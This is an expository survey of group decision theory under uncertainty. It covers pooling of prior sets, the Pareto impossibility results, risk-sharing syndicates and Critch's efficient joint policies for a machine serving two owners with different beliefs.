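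Pairing every probability with every utility function can make an option admissible even though everyone rejects it. Suppose Ada and Ben can choose only between the neighbour's plan (a tractor if the summer is dry and a barn if it is wet) and its reverse. The reverse plan has the higher expected utility under Ada's probabilities and Ben's utilities, so it is E-admissible even though both owners prefer the neighbour's plan. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane objected to Levi's proposal for this reason.

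Their alternative keeps each member's beliefs attached to that member's values. The group has a set of pairs, each with a probability and a utility function, and it strictly prefers one act to another only if every pair gives the first act a higher expected utility. For Ada and Ben, the set can be just their own two pairs, and the group then prefers the neighbour's plan. The set need not be connected, so it can contain both owners' pairs without any of the compromises between them.

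This avoids the impossibility, but a group with only these two pairs ranks options only where Ada and Ben already agree. They disagree about vines and barley, so the group leaves those two unranked.

Compromises between probabilities can cause trouble even when everyone has the same values. *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups* (Seidenfeld 2012) describes two experts treating a patient who may have an allergy. One drug works only if the patient doesn't have the allergy, and another works only if the patient does. A third plan is to spend 0.01 to find out the weather in China, then choose the drug according to the weather.

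| Option | Value to expert 1 | Value to expert 2 | Value with averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for patients without the allergy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Drug for patients with the allergy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Choose by the weather in China | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both experts consider the weather irrelevant to the allergy, and neither would choose the third plan. But the expert who thinks the allergy is more likely also thinks one kind of weather is more likely, so when their probabilities are averaged, the weather and the allergy appear correlated and the third plan comes out best. Levi's prior sets contain every average of their members, so this plan is E-admissible. It would not be if the set contained only the experts' own two probabilities.

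Comparing the options two at a time would not exclude the third plan, because for each drug, one of the experts considers the plan better. Seidenfeld concludes that a theory of consensus should start from choices among whole menus of options, and that a team should reject whatever all its members would reject.

### The worst case and the unanimity rule

Most later work uses one of two other rules. To see how they differ, suppose Ada now considers every probability of a dry summer from 0.5 to 0.8 plausible. With her original utilities, vines are worth between 5 and 8 to her, and barley is worth 6.

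*Maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1989, values an act by its lowest expected utility over the prior set P:

V(f) = min over p in P of [p(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + … + p(sₖ)·u(f(sₖ))].

Ada compares 5 with 6 and sows barley. This rule ranks every pair of acts.

Under the economist Truman Bewley's *unanimity rule*, an agent prefers one act to another only if the first has a higher expected utility for every probability in the set. Barley is better if the probability of a dry summer is below 0.6 and vines are better if it is above, so Ada has no preference. If barley were worth only 4, she would prefer vines under both rules.

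In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare maxmin and E-admissibility with *maximality*, which permits any option that Bewley's rule does not rank below another. All three agree with expected utility when the set contains a single probability.

### Members who fear different things

Judging options by their worst case over a set of priors (maxmin) makes the impossibility worse. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) found that the impossibility can then arise even when all members have the same set of priors.

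Suppose Ada and Ben both consider probabilities of a dry summer from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. Ada values the tractor at 1, Ben values the barn at 1, and each values the other purchase and a repair bill at 0. The neighbour's plan is worth 0.3 to Ada, who fears a wet summer, and 0.3 to Ben, who fears a dry one. Someone then offers a lottery with a known 35 per cent chance of the tractor, 35 per cent chance of the barn and 30 per cent chance of the repair bill. The lottery is worth 0.35 to each, so both prefer it to the plan.

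A group that adds up the owners' utilities gets 1 from the plan in either summer and only 0.7 from the lottery. If it also judges by the worst case, it prefers the plan and violates weak Pareto. For any other positive weights, a lottery worth slightly more than 0.3 to each owner creates the same conflict.

The general theorem covers maxmin and most other standard models of caution about unknown probabilities, including versions in which utility depends on the state. It assumes that the group's preferences belong to the same broad class as the members', that the group respects weak Pareto, and that the members' values are diverse in the sense of Mongin's theorem. The group's value for an act that depends on a single event must then be a weighted sum of the members' values. Two members can both have positive weight only if they are *neutral* towards uncertainty about that event, meaning that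 a mixture of two equally good acts is always exactly as good as each of them, so a member who isn't neutral either controls the group or has no influence.

Gajdos and colleagues argue that the restricted Pareto condition does not help, because the members already have the same set of priors. Yet Ada and Ben's agreement on the lottery resembles spurious unanimity, since each undervalues the plan by using a different forecast within their shared range. Under any one forecast, their expected utilities from the plan add up to 1, so the group seems to have a good reason to overrule them.

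The group can respect its members' agreement by adding up their worst-case values, which gives 0.6 for the plan and 0.7 for the lottery. But it then prefers the lottery even though the plan has higher utility for the group in both summers. Gajdos and colleagues point out that such a group can't use dominance arguments and has no complete ranking of acts given that an event has happened.

### Pooling prior sets when values agree

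Pooling becomes possible if members share the same utilities, because they then agree on which outcomes are worse. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, consider a decision maker who consults experts about global warming before investing in a business. The experts adopt the decision maker's utility function, and everyone uses maxmin.

The decision maker chooses a set Λ of possible weightings of the experts. If expert i values an act *f* at Jᵢ(f), the decision maker values it at

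J₀(f) = min over λ in Λ of [λ₁J₁(f) + … + λₙJₙ(f)].

The decision maker would get the same value by averaging the experts' probabilities in every way Λ allows, then applying maxmin to the resulting set of priors. The decision maker can therefore use the experts' final valuations without asking for their full ranges.

Suppose nine experts give an event a probability of 0.4 and one gives it 0.1. A decision maker who allows any weights on the experts must consider every probability from 0.1 to 0.4. The range would be the same if nine experts had said 0.1 and one had said 0.4. If each expert's weight must lie between 0.05 and 0.15, the range is 0.355 to 0.385 in the first case and 0.115 to 0.145 in the second. The choice of Λ, the set of allowed weights, therefore determines both how much the majority counts and how wide the range of probabilities is.

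The theorem derives this rule from a condition stronger than unanimity. If every expert values an act at least as highly as some weighted average of their values for other acts, with the same weights for every expert, the decision maker must do so too. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* derives the rule from ordinary unanimity, assuming that the procedure must work for all possible expert opinions and that the value of an act must depend only on the experts' values for that act. These results avoid the impossibility for a decision maker with settled aims and a panel of advisers, but not for people who want different things.

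### Overlapping forecasts

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) uses Bewley's rule to get around the impossibility result for members with different values. Suppose the European Commission is assessing a climate policy. The French government puts the probability of 4°C of warming under that policy at between 10 and 50 per cent, and the British government puts it at between 40 and 60 per cent. The Commission must consider one policy at least as good as another whenever each government does so under every probability it finds plausible.

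The theorem assumes that everyone, including the Commission, has one utility function and uses Bewley's rule, and that the governments' utilities are diverse. The condition then holds if and only if:

- the Commission's utility is a weighted sum of the governments' utilities, with no negative weights and at least one positive; and
- its prior set lies inside the prior set of every government with a positive weight.

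If both governments count, the Commission must use probabilities between 40 and 50 per cent.

To see why, suppose a bet affects only Britain and is worth taking if the probability of 4°C of warming is above 40 per cent. Britain accepts the bet under every probability in its range, and France is indifferent. The Commission must therefore accept it, which would be impossible if it also considered 30 per cent plausible. Similarly, a bet that affects only France prevents the Commission from considering probabilities above 50 per cent plausible.

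Overlap helps because any change that each government favours under all its own forecasts also benefits both under the forecasts they share. Such a change therefore passes the no-betting test, at least in the version that allows ties.

This approach fails if the ranges have no probability in common. If France's range were 10 to 30 per cent, the Commission would have to ignore one government's interests. If both governments had exact but different probabilities, the Commission would have to copy one government, even though the theorem lets it leave policies unranked. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane avoided this result by leaving the group's values unsettled as well as its beliefs. A single government with an exact forecast and a positive weight would also impose that forecast on everyone, even if its grounds for certainty were poor.

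Crès and colleagues raise a different doubt about overlaps. In their example, one expert thinks state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and another thinks it is at most as likely. The only probability they share is one half, so a decision maker who uses the overlap becomes certain that the odds are even after hearing two uncertain experts. Whether this is a mistake seems to depend on where the ranges come from. If Britain has evidence against everything below 40 per cent and France has evidence against everything above 50, their combined evidence supports the range from 40 to 50. But if the ranges only express each government's doubts about its own model, the overlap may be an accident.

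When members' ranges don't overlap, Danan and colleagues restrict the condition to *common-taste* acts, whose possible outcomes all members value alike, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The group's utility is still a weighted sum, but its prior set can contain any weighted averages of probabilities that members find plausible. The Commission can use any part of the range from 10 to 60 per cent, even if France's range stops at 30. It could also settle on exactly 60 per cent, so the condition gives rather weak guidance. The belief-neutral criterion is the special case in which members have exact probabilities and the group keeps every weighted average of them.

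Danan and colleagues describe two related ways around the impossibility. Xiangyu Qu (2017) used the common-taste restriction to obtain averaged probabilities and summed utilities when everyone maximizes expected utility, and studied a stronger version of the restriction for groups that use maxmin. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), by Shiri Alon and Gabi Gayer, assumes that members have exact probabilities and the group uses maxmin. The group must respect a preference that every member would have under each member's forecast, which is the idea behind Unanimity Pareto dominance. The result is a weighted sum of utilities and a prior set made of averages of the members' probabilities. All these rules avoid the impossibility by weakening the Pareto principle, so they can reject an act that every member prefers.

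### Why sharing plausible forecasts may not be enough

In Bewley's model a probability is either plausible or not. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows degrees of plausibility. Each agent gives every probability p a penalty c(p), which is zero for the most plausible ones and larger for those the agent takes less seriously. The agent considers *f* at least as good as *g* if, for every p,

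(expected utility of *f* under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of *g* under p).

Suppose Ada's penalty is 100(p − 0.55)², where p is the probability of a dry summer. At 0.7, vines would be worth 7 and barley only 6, but the penalty of 2.25 more than covers the difference. Barley's value plus the penalty also exceeds the value of vines at every other probability, so Ada prefers barley. Bewley's rule would give her no preference if she considered both 0.55 and 0.7 plausible.

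This flexibility makes the impossibility harder to avoid. Nakamura keeps the full Pareto principle and assumes diverse utilities. The group's penalty for each probability must then be at least as large as each member's penalty multiplied by that member's weight. The group's penalty must also be zero for at least one probability, because some probability has to be the most plausible. If Ben's penalty is 100(p − 0.56)², no probability has a zero penalty for both owners, so one of them must have a weight of zero. The group has to ignore that owner even though Ada and Ben's forecasts differ by one percentage point and they take nearly the same range of probabilities seriously.

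These preferences can be intransitive as well as incomplete, so the group cannot avoid the impossibility even by giving up both properties. Bewley's model is the special case in which all plausible probabilities are equally plausible, which is why overlap was enough there. That way around the impossibility seems fragile, because few people would treat 41 per cent as fully plausible and 39 per cent as impossible.

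Under Bewley's rule, people often have no preference between two options, and the usual Pareto principle does not take this into account. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura propose a *dual* principle: if no member considers *f* at least as good as *g*, the group must not do so either.

In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives the first politician 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives the second the reverse. Both consider probabilities of state A from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. As that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the first politician's expected utility from the reform rises from −50 to 10 and the second's falls from 10 to −50. For each of them, the reform is better under some plausible probability, so neither considers the status quo at least as good as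 the reform. By the dual principle, the group can't either. But the reform lowers their total utility by 40 in both states, so a group that weighs them equally must prefer the status quo.

Under the dual principle, a group whose members have diverse utilities can give weight to several of them only if they all have the same precise probability. Sharing a set of priors is not enough, because the first politician relies on one end of the set and the second on the other. This result is a stronger objection to the dual principle than to prior sets, since a group has little reason to keep open a reform that does more harm than good in every state.

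The principle is more useful when applied only to common-taste acts. Suppose both politicians would get 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so that the reform is worthwhile only if A has a probability of at least 0.7. One considers 0.6 to 0.8 plausible and the other 0.2 to 0.3, so neither is ready to endorse the reform. The common-taste condition of Danan and colleagues would let the group adopt 0.8 alone and go ahead. The dual version forbids this. It requires the group's prior set to contain, for every choice of one plausible probability from each member, some average of those probabilities. Choosing 0.6 and 0.3 here means the set must contain a probability between them. If all members have the same prior set, the two conditions together require the group to adopt it, so the group can't have a complete expected-utility ranking unless that set contains only one probability.

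Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply the dual principle to members who agree on the probabilities but are unsure of their own values. Each member has a set of utility functions, and so does the group. If all the members' utility functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way, the principle holds exactly when, for every way of picking one function from each member, the group's set contains a weighted sum of those picked. No dictator is necessary, because opposed beliefs can't cancel opposed values when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

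### Indecision, caution and unwelcome news

A group that uses a set of priors may be unable to decide. Suppose Ada and Ben have their original crop utilities, equal weights and exact forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4, and the group treats every probability from 0.4 to 0.7 as plausible. Vines are then worth between 6.4 and 11.2 to the group and barley is worth 11, so Bewley's rule does not rank them.

Bewley suggested keeping the status quo unless an alternative is better under every plausible probability. The owners would then keep whichever crop the field already has, vines or barley. Two groups with the same beliefs and values can therefore act differently only because they started with different crops. But if the owners ignore the status quo, they might exchange vines for barley, then barley for slightly poorer vines worth 15.9 instead of 16 in a dry summer. Neither exchange alone leaves the group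 worse off under every forecast it considers, but the two together do.

Indecision can also be useful. Seidenfeld reports a clinical trial of two drugs for controlling blood pressure during open-heart surgery, in which the researchers collected five experts' opinions and updated those opinions as results came in. If all five favoured one drug for a patient, the patient received it. If they were divided, the researchers chose the drug that would make the trial most informative. This way, no patient received a treatment that every expert thought worse.

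A group that must always decide can complete its ranking. Danan and colleagues prove that any transitive way of doing so, given a mild continuity condition, values each act at

α × (its lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (its highest expected utility),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and can vary from act to act. It measures caution, and maxmin is the case in which α is always 1. With the same α for every act, Ada and Ben's group plants vines only if α is below about 0.04. The forecasts and utilities don't determine α, so the owners now have something else to disagree about.

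Caution also leads to inconsistency when the group learns something. Suppose a prize is worth 1 to both owners, and the group still considers probabilities of a dry summer from 0.4 to 0.7 plausible. A fair coin toss will decide whether they win the prize if the summer is dry (heads) or if it is wet (tails). Before the toss, the chance of winning is one half under every forecast, so a maxmin group prefers this bet to a sure 0.45. After heads, the chance ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, and after tails, from 0.3 to 0.6. The group now values the bet at 0.4 or 0.3, so it prefers the sure 0.45 however the coin landed.

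This effect is called *dilation*. Seeing the coin gives no information about the weather, but it is certain to widen the range of probabilities for winning the prize. If a maxmin group expects to be able to exchange its ticket for the sure 0.45 after the toss, it would pay not to see the coin. Shared evidence often narrows a set of priors instead. Seidenfeld advises researchers who use such sets to design their experiments so that dilation can't occur.

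## Dividing a shared resource between people with different beliefs

Most ways around the impossibility theorems weaken the ex ante Pareto principle. A group can instead keep the principle and ask which agreements satisfy it. An agreement is *Pareto efficient* if no other feasible agreement is better for one member and at least as good for the rest, when each member judges by their own probabilities. When members divide something that can be split into any amounts, such as money or grain, efficient agreements have a simple form and usually include a bet.

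The theory began in insurance with Borch (1962), *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, which studied insurance companies that exchange parts of their risks. Borch assumed that the companies agree on the probabilities. In that case, every efficient treaty pools all their risks, and each company's share depends only on the total. Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, defended the assumption by arguing that reinsurers are supposed to deal in good faith and hide nothing.

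Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, studied groups whose members make a common decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. He let the members of such a *syndicate* differ in both their probabilities and their willingness to take risks, and asked when the group acts like one person.

### Trading until nobody can gain

Suppose someone will draw a red or green ball, and Alice and Bob will then divide 100 units of grain. Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. Each has logarithmic utility, u(x) = ln x, so an extra unit is worth 1/x to someone who already has x.

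If they plan to take 50 each, Alice would give up about nine units in the green state for one more in the red state, because she thinks red is nine times as likely. Bob would give up about nine units in the red state for one more in the green state. Both therefore gain if Alice gives Bob some of her grain in the green state in return for some of his in the red state. As they trade, Alice has more grain in the red state and less in the green one, so further red units are worth less to her. They can keep gaining from trade until both would exchange red for green at the same rate.

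In general, member i's rate of exchange between states s and t is

Pᵢ(s)·uᵢ′(xᵢ(s)) / [Pᵢ(t)·uᵢ′(xᵢ(t))],

where xᵢ(s) is the member's share in state s and uᵢ′ is their *marginal utility*, the value of a little more. If these rates are the same for everyone, each member's products of probability and marginal utility are a fixed multiple of everyone else's. There are then positive weights w₁ to wₙ such that, in every state s,

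w₁·P₁(s)·u₁′(x₁(s)) = … = wₙ·Pₙ(s)·uₙ′(xₙ(s)).

This is the condition for an efficient division, as long as the members dislike risk and everyone receives something in every state. A division that meets it also maximizes w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ, the weighted sum of the members' own expected utilities, because moving a little grain from one member to another changes the sum by the difference between their two products, which is zero.

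When everyone has the same probabilities, the probabilities cancel out of the condition and the shares depend only on the total, as in Borch's treaties. When the probabilities differ, a member who thinks a state relatively likely must have a lower marginal utility there, and therefore a larger share. Gollier (2006), in *Whom should we believe?*, points out that members will take on risk by betting with each other even if the total is certain.

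### Shares in proportion to weight times probability

With logarithmic utility the condition is easy to solve. Each member's wᵢPᵢ(s)/xᵢ(s) must be equal, so shares are proportional to weight times probability:

xᵢ(s) = T(s) × wᵢPᵢ(s) / [w₁P₁(s) + … + wₙPₙ(s)],

where T(s) is the total in state s. With equal weights, Alice receives 90 units if the ball is red and 10 if it is green, and Bob receives the rest. Starting from 50 each, this is a bet of 40 units at even odds.

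Alice's expected utility is 0.9 × ln 90 + 0.1 × ln 10, or about 4.28. An equal split gives her ln 50, about 3.91, so she gains about 0.37, and by symmetry Bob gains the same. Each of them considers the bet as good as 72 units for certain, which makes 144 units in total, although they have only 100 to share. The excess comes entirely from their disagreement, and the bet is not an improvement under no-betting Pareto dominance.

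Alice and Bob could reach the same division through a market. Suppose each owns 50 units in either state, and claims to one unit if red and one unit if green cost 0.5 each. Someone with logarithmic utility divides their wealth between the two kinds of claim in proportion to the probabilities they assign to the states. Alice therefore spends 45 on red claims, which buys 90 units, and 5 on green claims, which buys 10. The weights in such a market are the members' shares of the initial wealth. If Alice had owned 80 of the 100 units, she would have received about 97 if red and 31 if green.

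Efficiency alone does not determine the weights. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) notes that different weights produce infinitely many efficient rules, and that Bühlmann and Jewell proposed in 1979 choosing among them by requiring long-run fairness. Without such a condition, the members have to bargain over the weights.

### A group with one probability for its total

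Now suppose Alice and Bob can influence the total. They can keep the sure 100 units, or invest them in a project that yields 160 if the ball is red and 50 if it is green. They will divide whatever results efficiently, with weights that sum to 1. Putting the logarithmic shares into the weighted sum of their expected utilities gives

q(s₁)·ln T(s₁) + … + q(sₖ)·ln T(sₖ) + a constant, where q(s) = w₁P₁(s) + … + wₙPₙ(s).

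The constant depends on the members' weights and probabilities, but not on the totals. So the group ranks totals as a single person with logarithmic utility and probabilities q would. Economists call this imaginary person a *representative agent*. The probabilities q come from linear pooling, which here follows from efficient sharing rather than from an axiom about beliefs.

With equal weights, q gives red a probability of 0.5. The project is then only as good as a sure total of √(160 × 50), about 89 units, so the group declines it. If Alice's weight is 0.8, the group's probability of red is 0.74, which is above the roughly 0.6 needed to make the project worth accepting, so the group invests. The same weights fix both how much grain each member gets and how much their forecast counts, so members can't dispute how the grain is divided without also disputing how much each forecast should count.

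The result is different with exponential utility, uᵢ(x) = −exp(−x/tᵢ). The number tᵢ is the member's *risk tolerance*, which here stays the same however much they have. Solving the condition for each share gives

xᵢ(s) = tᵢ × [ln(wᵢPᵢ(s)/tᵢ) − ln m(s)],

where m(s) is the common value of the products in state s. The shares must add up to the total, and this requires m(s) to be proportional to

exp(−T(s)/t) × P₁(s)^(t₁/t) × … × Pₙ(s)^(tₙ/t), where t = t₁ + … + tₙ.

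One person with risk tolerance t would value extra grain in each state this way if their probabilities were a geometric average of the members', with each member weighted by their share of the group's risk tolerance. Gollier credits this result to Rubinstein (1974). If Alice's odds on red are 9, Bob's are 1/9, and Alice tolerates three times as much risk as Bob, the group's odds on red are 9^(3/4) × (1/9)^(1/4) = 3, a probability of 0.75.

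The group's beliefs no longer depend on the weights w₁ to wₙ, which affect only fixed payments between the members. Alice and Bob can therefore choose a project first and argue about the division afterwards. With logarithmic utility, they can't separate the two questions.

Gollier finds that in both cases a member's influence on the group's probability for a state is proportional to the share of the group's risk that they bear in that state. A member whom the others fully insure therefore has no influence. In the logarithmic example with equal weights, Alice holds 90 of the 100 units if the ball is red. If her probability of red were 1 per cent higher, at 0.909, the group's probability would rise by 0.9 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.5045.

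### Why the representative's probability is not a forecast

The group's probability for a state can lie outside the range of the members' probabilities. Suppose there are three states, and Alice and Bob have equal weights and equal risk tolerance.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Group, logarithmic utility | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
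| Group, exponential utility | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 |

Alice and Bob both think state 3 has a probability of 0.1, yet with exponential utility and a certain total, the group would give up as much as 0.15 units per unit of grain added in that state, if the addition is small. The figure is higher than 0.1 because Alice and Bob have bet on states 1 and 2, and each expects to win and be well off. Neither wins anything in state 3, so extra grain there is worth relatively more to both of them. The group can rely on 0.15 when deciding what to buy, but it is a poor estimate of state 3's probability.

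Market prices can be misread in the same way. *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) shows that prices in a betting market equal the traders' average probability if and only if their common utility function is logarithmic. Gollier applies the idea to the stock market, where people who disagree about average growth disagree most, in relative terms, about booms and slumps. In one simulation, this disagreement raised the extra return on shares over safe assets from 0.25 to 1.11 per cent a year. Gollier acknowledges that the disagreement was extreme, with one group expecting consumption to grow by 9.2 per cent a year and the other expecting it to shrink by 5.1 per cent.

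### Wilson's condition

If all members have the same probabilities and the weights are fixed, a representative always exists. When probabilities differ, whether one exists depends on how each member's risk tolerance changes as their share grows. Risk tolerance is −u′(x)/u″(x), which equals x for logarithmic utility, 2x for square-root utility and a constant for exponential utility.

Wilson's condition is that each member's risk tolerance is a linear function of their share, with the same slope for everyone. In any given state, each member then receives a fixed amount plus a fixed fraction of the total. The logarithmic group satisfies the condition with a slope of 1 and the exponential group with a slope of 0.

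To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose Bob's utility is square-root while Alice's is still logarithmic, and her weight is five times his. The table shows how the grain is divided for three totals, each the same in both states. It also shows the probability of red implied by the rate at which the two would exchange a little green grain for red.

| Total | Alice's share if red | Alice's share if green | Implied probability of red |
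|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 98.8 | 10.5 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 5,819 | 110 | 0.15 |

Bob's risk tolerance rises faster than Alice's, so he bears a larger share of the risk as the total grows, and the group's probability of red moves from close to hers to close to his. The group therefore has no fixed probability of red, although Alice and Bob each do. For any given market equilibrium, one can still find a belief that would make a single representative person content with the prices, and *Belief aggregation for representative agent models* (Zimper, 2022) gives formulas for it. But the formulas use the shares people hold in that equilibrium, so the belief may change when the total does.

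Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, found that linear sharing is sufficient but not always necessary for a group with different beliefs to act as one person, correcting Wilson's claim that it was both. Suppose Alice and Bob both have logarithmic utility and equal weights, so that together they act like one person who gives red a probability of 0.5. Carol, who has square-root utility and also gives red 0.5, joins them. The pair, taken as one person, agrees with her, so all three act like one person even though the shares are not linear in the total.

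This is a coincidence, and it depends on who joins first. Bob and Carol could not act as one person without Alice, so if they wanted to recruit her, they couldn't describe themselves by a single forecast and a single attitude to risk. She would have to know each one's beliefs and utility. The published version, *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983), shows that sharing must be linear if the group is to act as one person whatever its members believe. Wilson's original result still holds for a pair with different beliefs.

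### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

The logarithmic group maximizes expected utility with a single probability, respects every unanimous preference and copies neither member. This is consistent with the theorem about Dick and Jane because the representative ranks only totals, on the assumption that Alice and Bob will divide each total efficiently. The impossibility theorems concern a group that must also rank acts that fix what each person gets.

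Suppose Alice and Bob compare their agreement with its reverse, in which Alice receives 10 units if the ball is red and 90 if it is green. Each of them values the agreement at 4.28 and the reverse at 2.52, but the representative is indifferent between the two because the total is 100 in every case.

A group needs a probability of red and a utility for each division to rank such divisions by expected utility. If it counts the two members equally, 90 for Alice and 10 for Bob is as good as the opposite. The group is then indifferent between the agreement and its reverse, whatever probability it uses. This violates the Pareto principle, because both members prefer the agreement. The weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's own expected utilities ranks the agreement above its reverse, but it is not an expected utility calculated from a single probability.

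So the representative helps only if the group's choice affects its members solely through a total they can divide afterwards. It can't help two people decide whether to fight a duel, because a duel leaves nothing to divide. Ada and Ben could use a representative to choose between vines and barley if they sold the crop, split the money efficiently and cared only about the money. If Ben also wanted to look out on a field of barley, the choice would affect him directly, and no rule for sharing the money would remove that effect.

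Even with money, people may lack the contracts they need. Gollier calls efficient sharing the critical assumption of his model and says it is difficult to test. For example, if few homeowners in a region have earthquake insurance, this could be efficient because they and the insurers have different views of the risk. It could equally be because nobody offers a contract that would make both sides better off.

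## Joint policies that give more weight to the better predictor

Alice and Bob's agreement about the grain settled a single bet. Members who expect to make many decisions together and learn as they go need a *joint policy*, which is a rule agreed in advance for what to do on their behalf after each possible history of observations. If their beliefs differ, an efficient joint policy gives more and more weight to the wishes of whichever member predicted the observations better.

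Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, considered a closely related problem in which AI systems merge instead of trading. Dai argued that two rational systems might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into one that violates standard decision theory. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what two parties with different beliefs would have to build to get an efficient result. The parties might be a couple buying a domestic robot, or two nations deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system together. If they can't agree on a policy, they may build separate systems, perhaps in a race that leaves each of them less time to make its own system safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, noted in its announcement of the result, *New paper*, that developers disagree widely about how hard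 it is to align such systems with human values.

### One machine and two descriptions of its task

Critch describes the machine's task as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of acting over time with incomplete information. At each of n steps, the environment is in some state that the machine can't see directly. The machine receives an observation, such as a camera image, and then chooses an action. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state.

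Each member has their own description of this process, which consists of:

- the possible states of the environment;
- probabilities for the first state, and for how each action changes the state;
- probabilities for what the machine will observe in each state;
- a utility for each complete sequence of states.

The two descriptions must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. They can differ in everything else, including which states are possible. The utility of a sequence doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for each step. A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history of observations and actions.

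Member j's probability for a complete history is a product that starts with Pⱼ(s₁), the probability of the first state, and continues with three factors for each step i:

Pⱼ(oᵢ | sᵢ) · π(aᵢ | history so far) · Pⱼ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ).

These are the probabilities of the observation, the action and the next state. The members can disagree about the probabilities of the observation and the next state, but not about that of the action, because both know the policy.

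Critch also assumes that the members' current beliefs are common knowledge between them. These beliefs are posteriors that include whatever each member learned from the other while negotiating. The algebra of the theorem doesn't use this assumption. Critch makes it so that a member who sees how eager the other is to bet won't have second thoughts. If Bob had evidence that Alice lacked, she might want to trade some influence over the machine for it, and Critch leaves the terms of such trades as an open problem. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch called common knowledge of a disagreement very unrealistic. In Critch's experience, people who keep discussing a persistent disagreement always find some confusion or some difference in their information.

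The last assumption is that the machine can randomize between policies. Before it starts, it can draw a random number, use it to choose one policy, and follow that policy to the end.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will see a cake and either give it all to one of them or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. They disagree about which tint the cake will have in the robot's camera image. Alice assigns a probability of 0.9 to red and 0.1 to green, and Bob assigns the reverse. Neither cares about the colour.

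With three actions and two possible observations, there are nine policies that don't involve randomizing. Five of these are Pareto efficient.

| If the cake looks red | If it looks green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Alice | Halve it | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Halve it | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

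The policy in the middle row is a bet on the colour. Each member expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it, compared with 20 if the robot always halves the cake, so both prefer the bet.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the two utilities cannot produce this result, in which both members expect 27. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. The weighted sum is 30r if Alice gets the whole cake, 30(1 − r) if Bob does, and 20 if the robot halves it. If r is above 2/3, Alice gets the cake whatever its colour, and if r is below 1/3, Bob does. In between, the robot always halves it. At exactly 1/3, halving the cake and giving it to Bob are tied, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but Alice would still expect at most 20. At exactly 2/3, the same limit applies to Bob.

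### Why every efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum

Critch's proof begins by plotting each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical, each calculated from that member's own beliefs. If the robot randomizes between two policies, each member's expected utility is the weighted average of their expected utilities under the two, so the new point lies on the line between the old ones. The points for all policies therefore fill a convex polygon, and the efficient policies lie along its upper right edge.

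Through any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that has no achievable point beyond it. The slope of the line gives two weights, w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and together equal to 1, such that the policy maximizes

w₁·E₁[U₁] + w₂·E₂[U₂].

E₁ and E₂ are expectations under each member's own beliefs at the time of the agreement. In the cake example, the bet maximizes this sum whenever w₁ is between 2/11 and 9/11.

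Many weights lead to the same policy at a corner of the polygon, while the policies along a straight edge all tie under the same weights. When w₁ is exactly 9/11, the bet ties with the policy that gives Alice 29 and Bob 18. A coin toss between the two gives Alice 28 and Bob 22.5, and has the same weighted sum. If Alice could get 27.5 by buying her own robot, she would stay in the partnership for the coin toss but not for the bet, which gives her only 27. Weights alone can't ensure that the coin toss is chosen. Critch suggests changing the utilities very slightly to curve the edge, so that the members can aim for a particular point on it.

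The converse also holds, because any policy that maximizes such a sum is efficient in Critch's sense, meaning that no other policy is better for both members. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a stricter definition, under which no other policy can be better for one member without being worse for the other. Under that definition, the converse holds only if both weights are positive, because a machine that gives Bob no weight could waste things that only he values.

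### An agent that doesn't know whose world it is in

The second step combines the members' descriptions into one. Imagine that someone tosses a weighted coin before the machine starts and hides the result, B. With probability w₁, the environment works exactly as Alice believes and the goal is to maximize her utility. With probability w₂, it works as Bob believes and the goal is to maximize his. The expected utility of a policy in this imaginary problem is

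w₁·E₁[U₁] + w₂·E₂[U₂],

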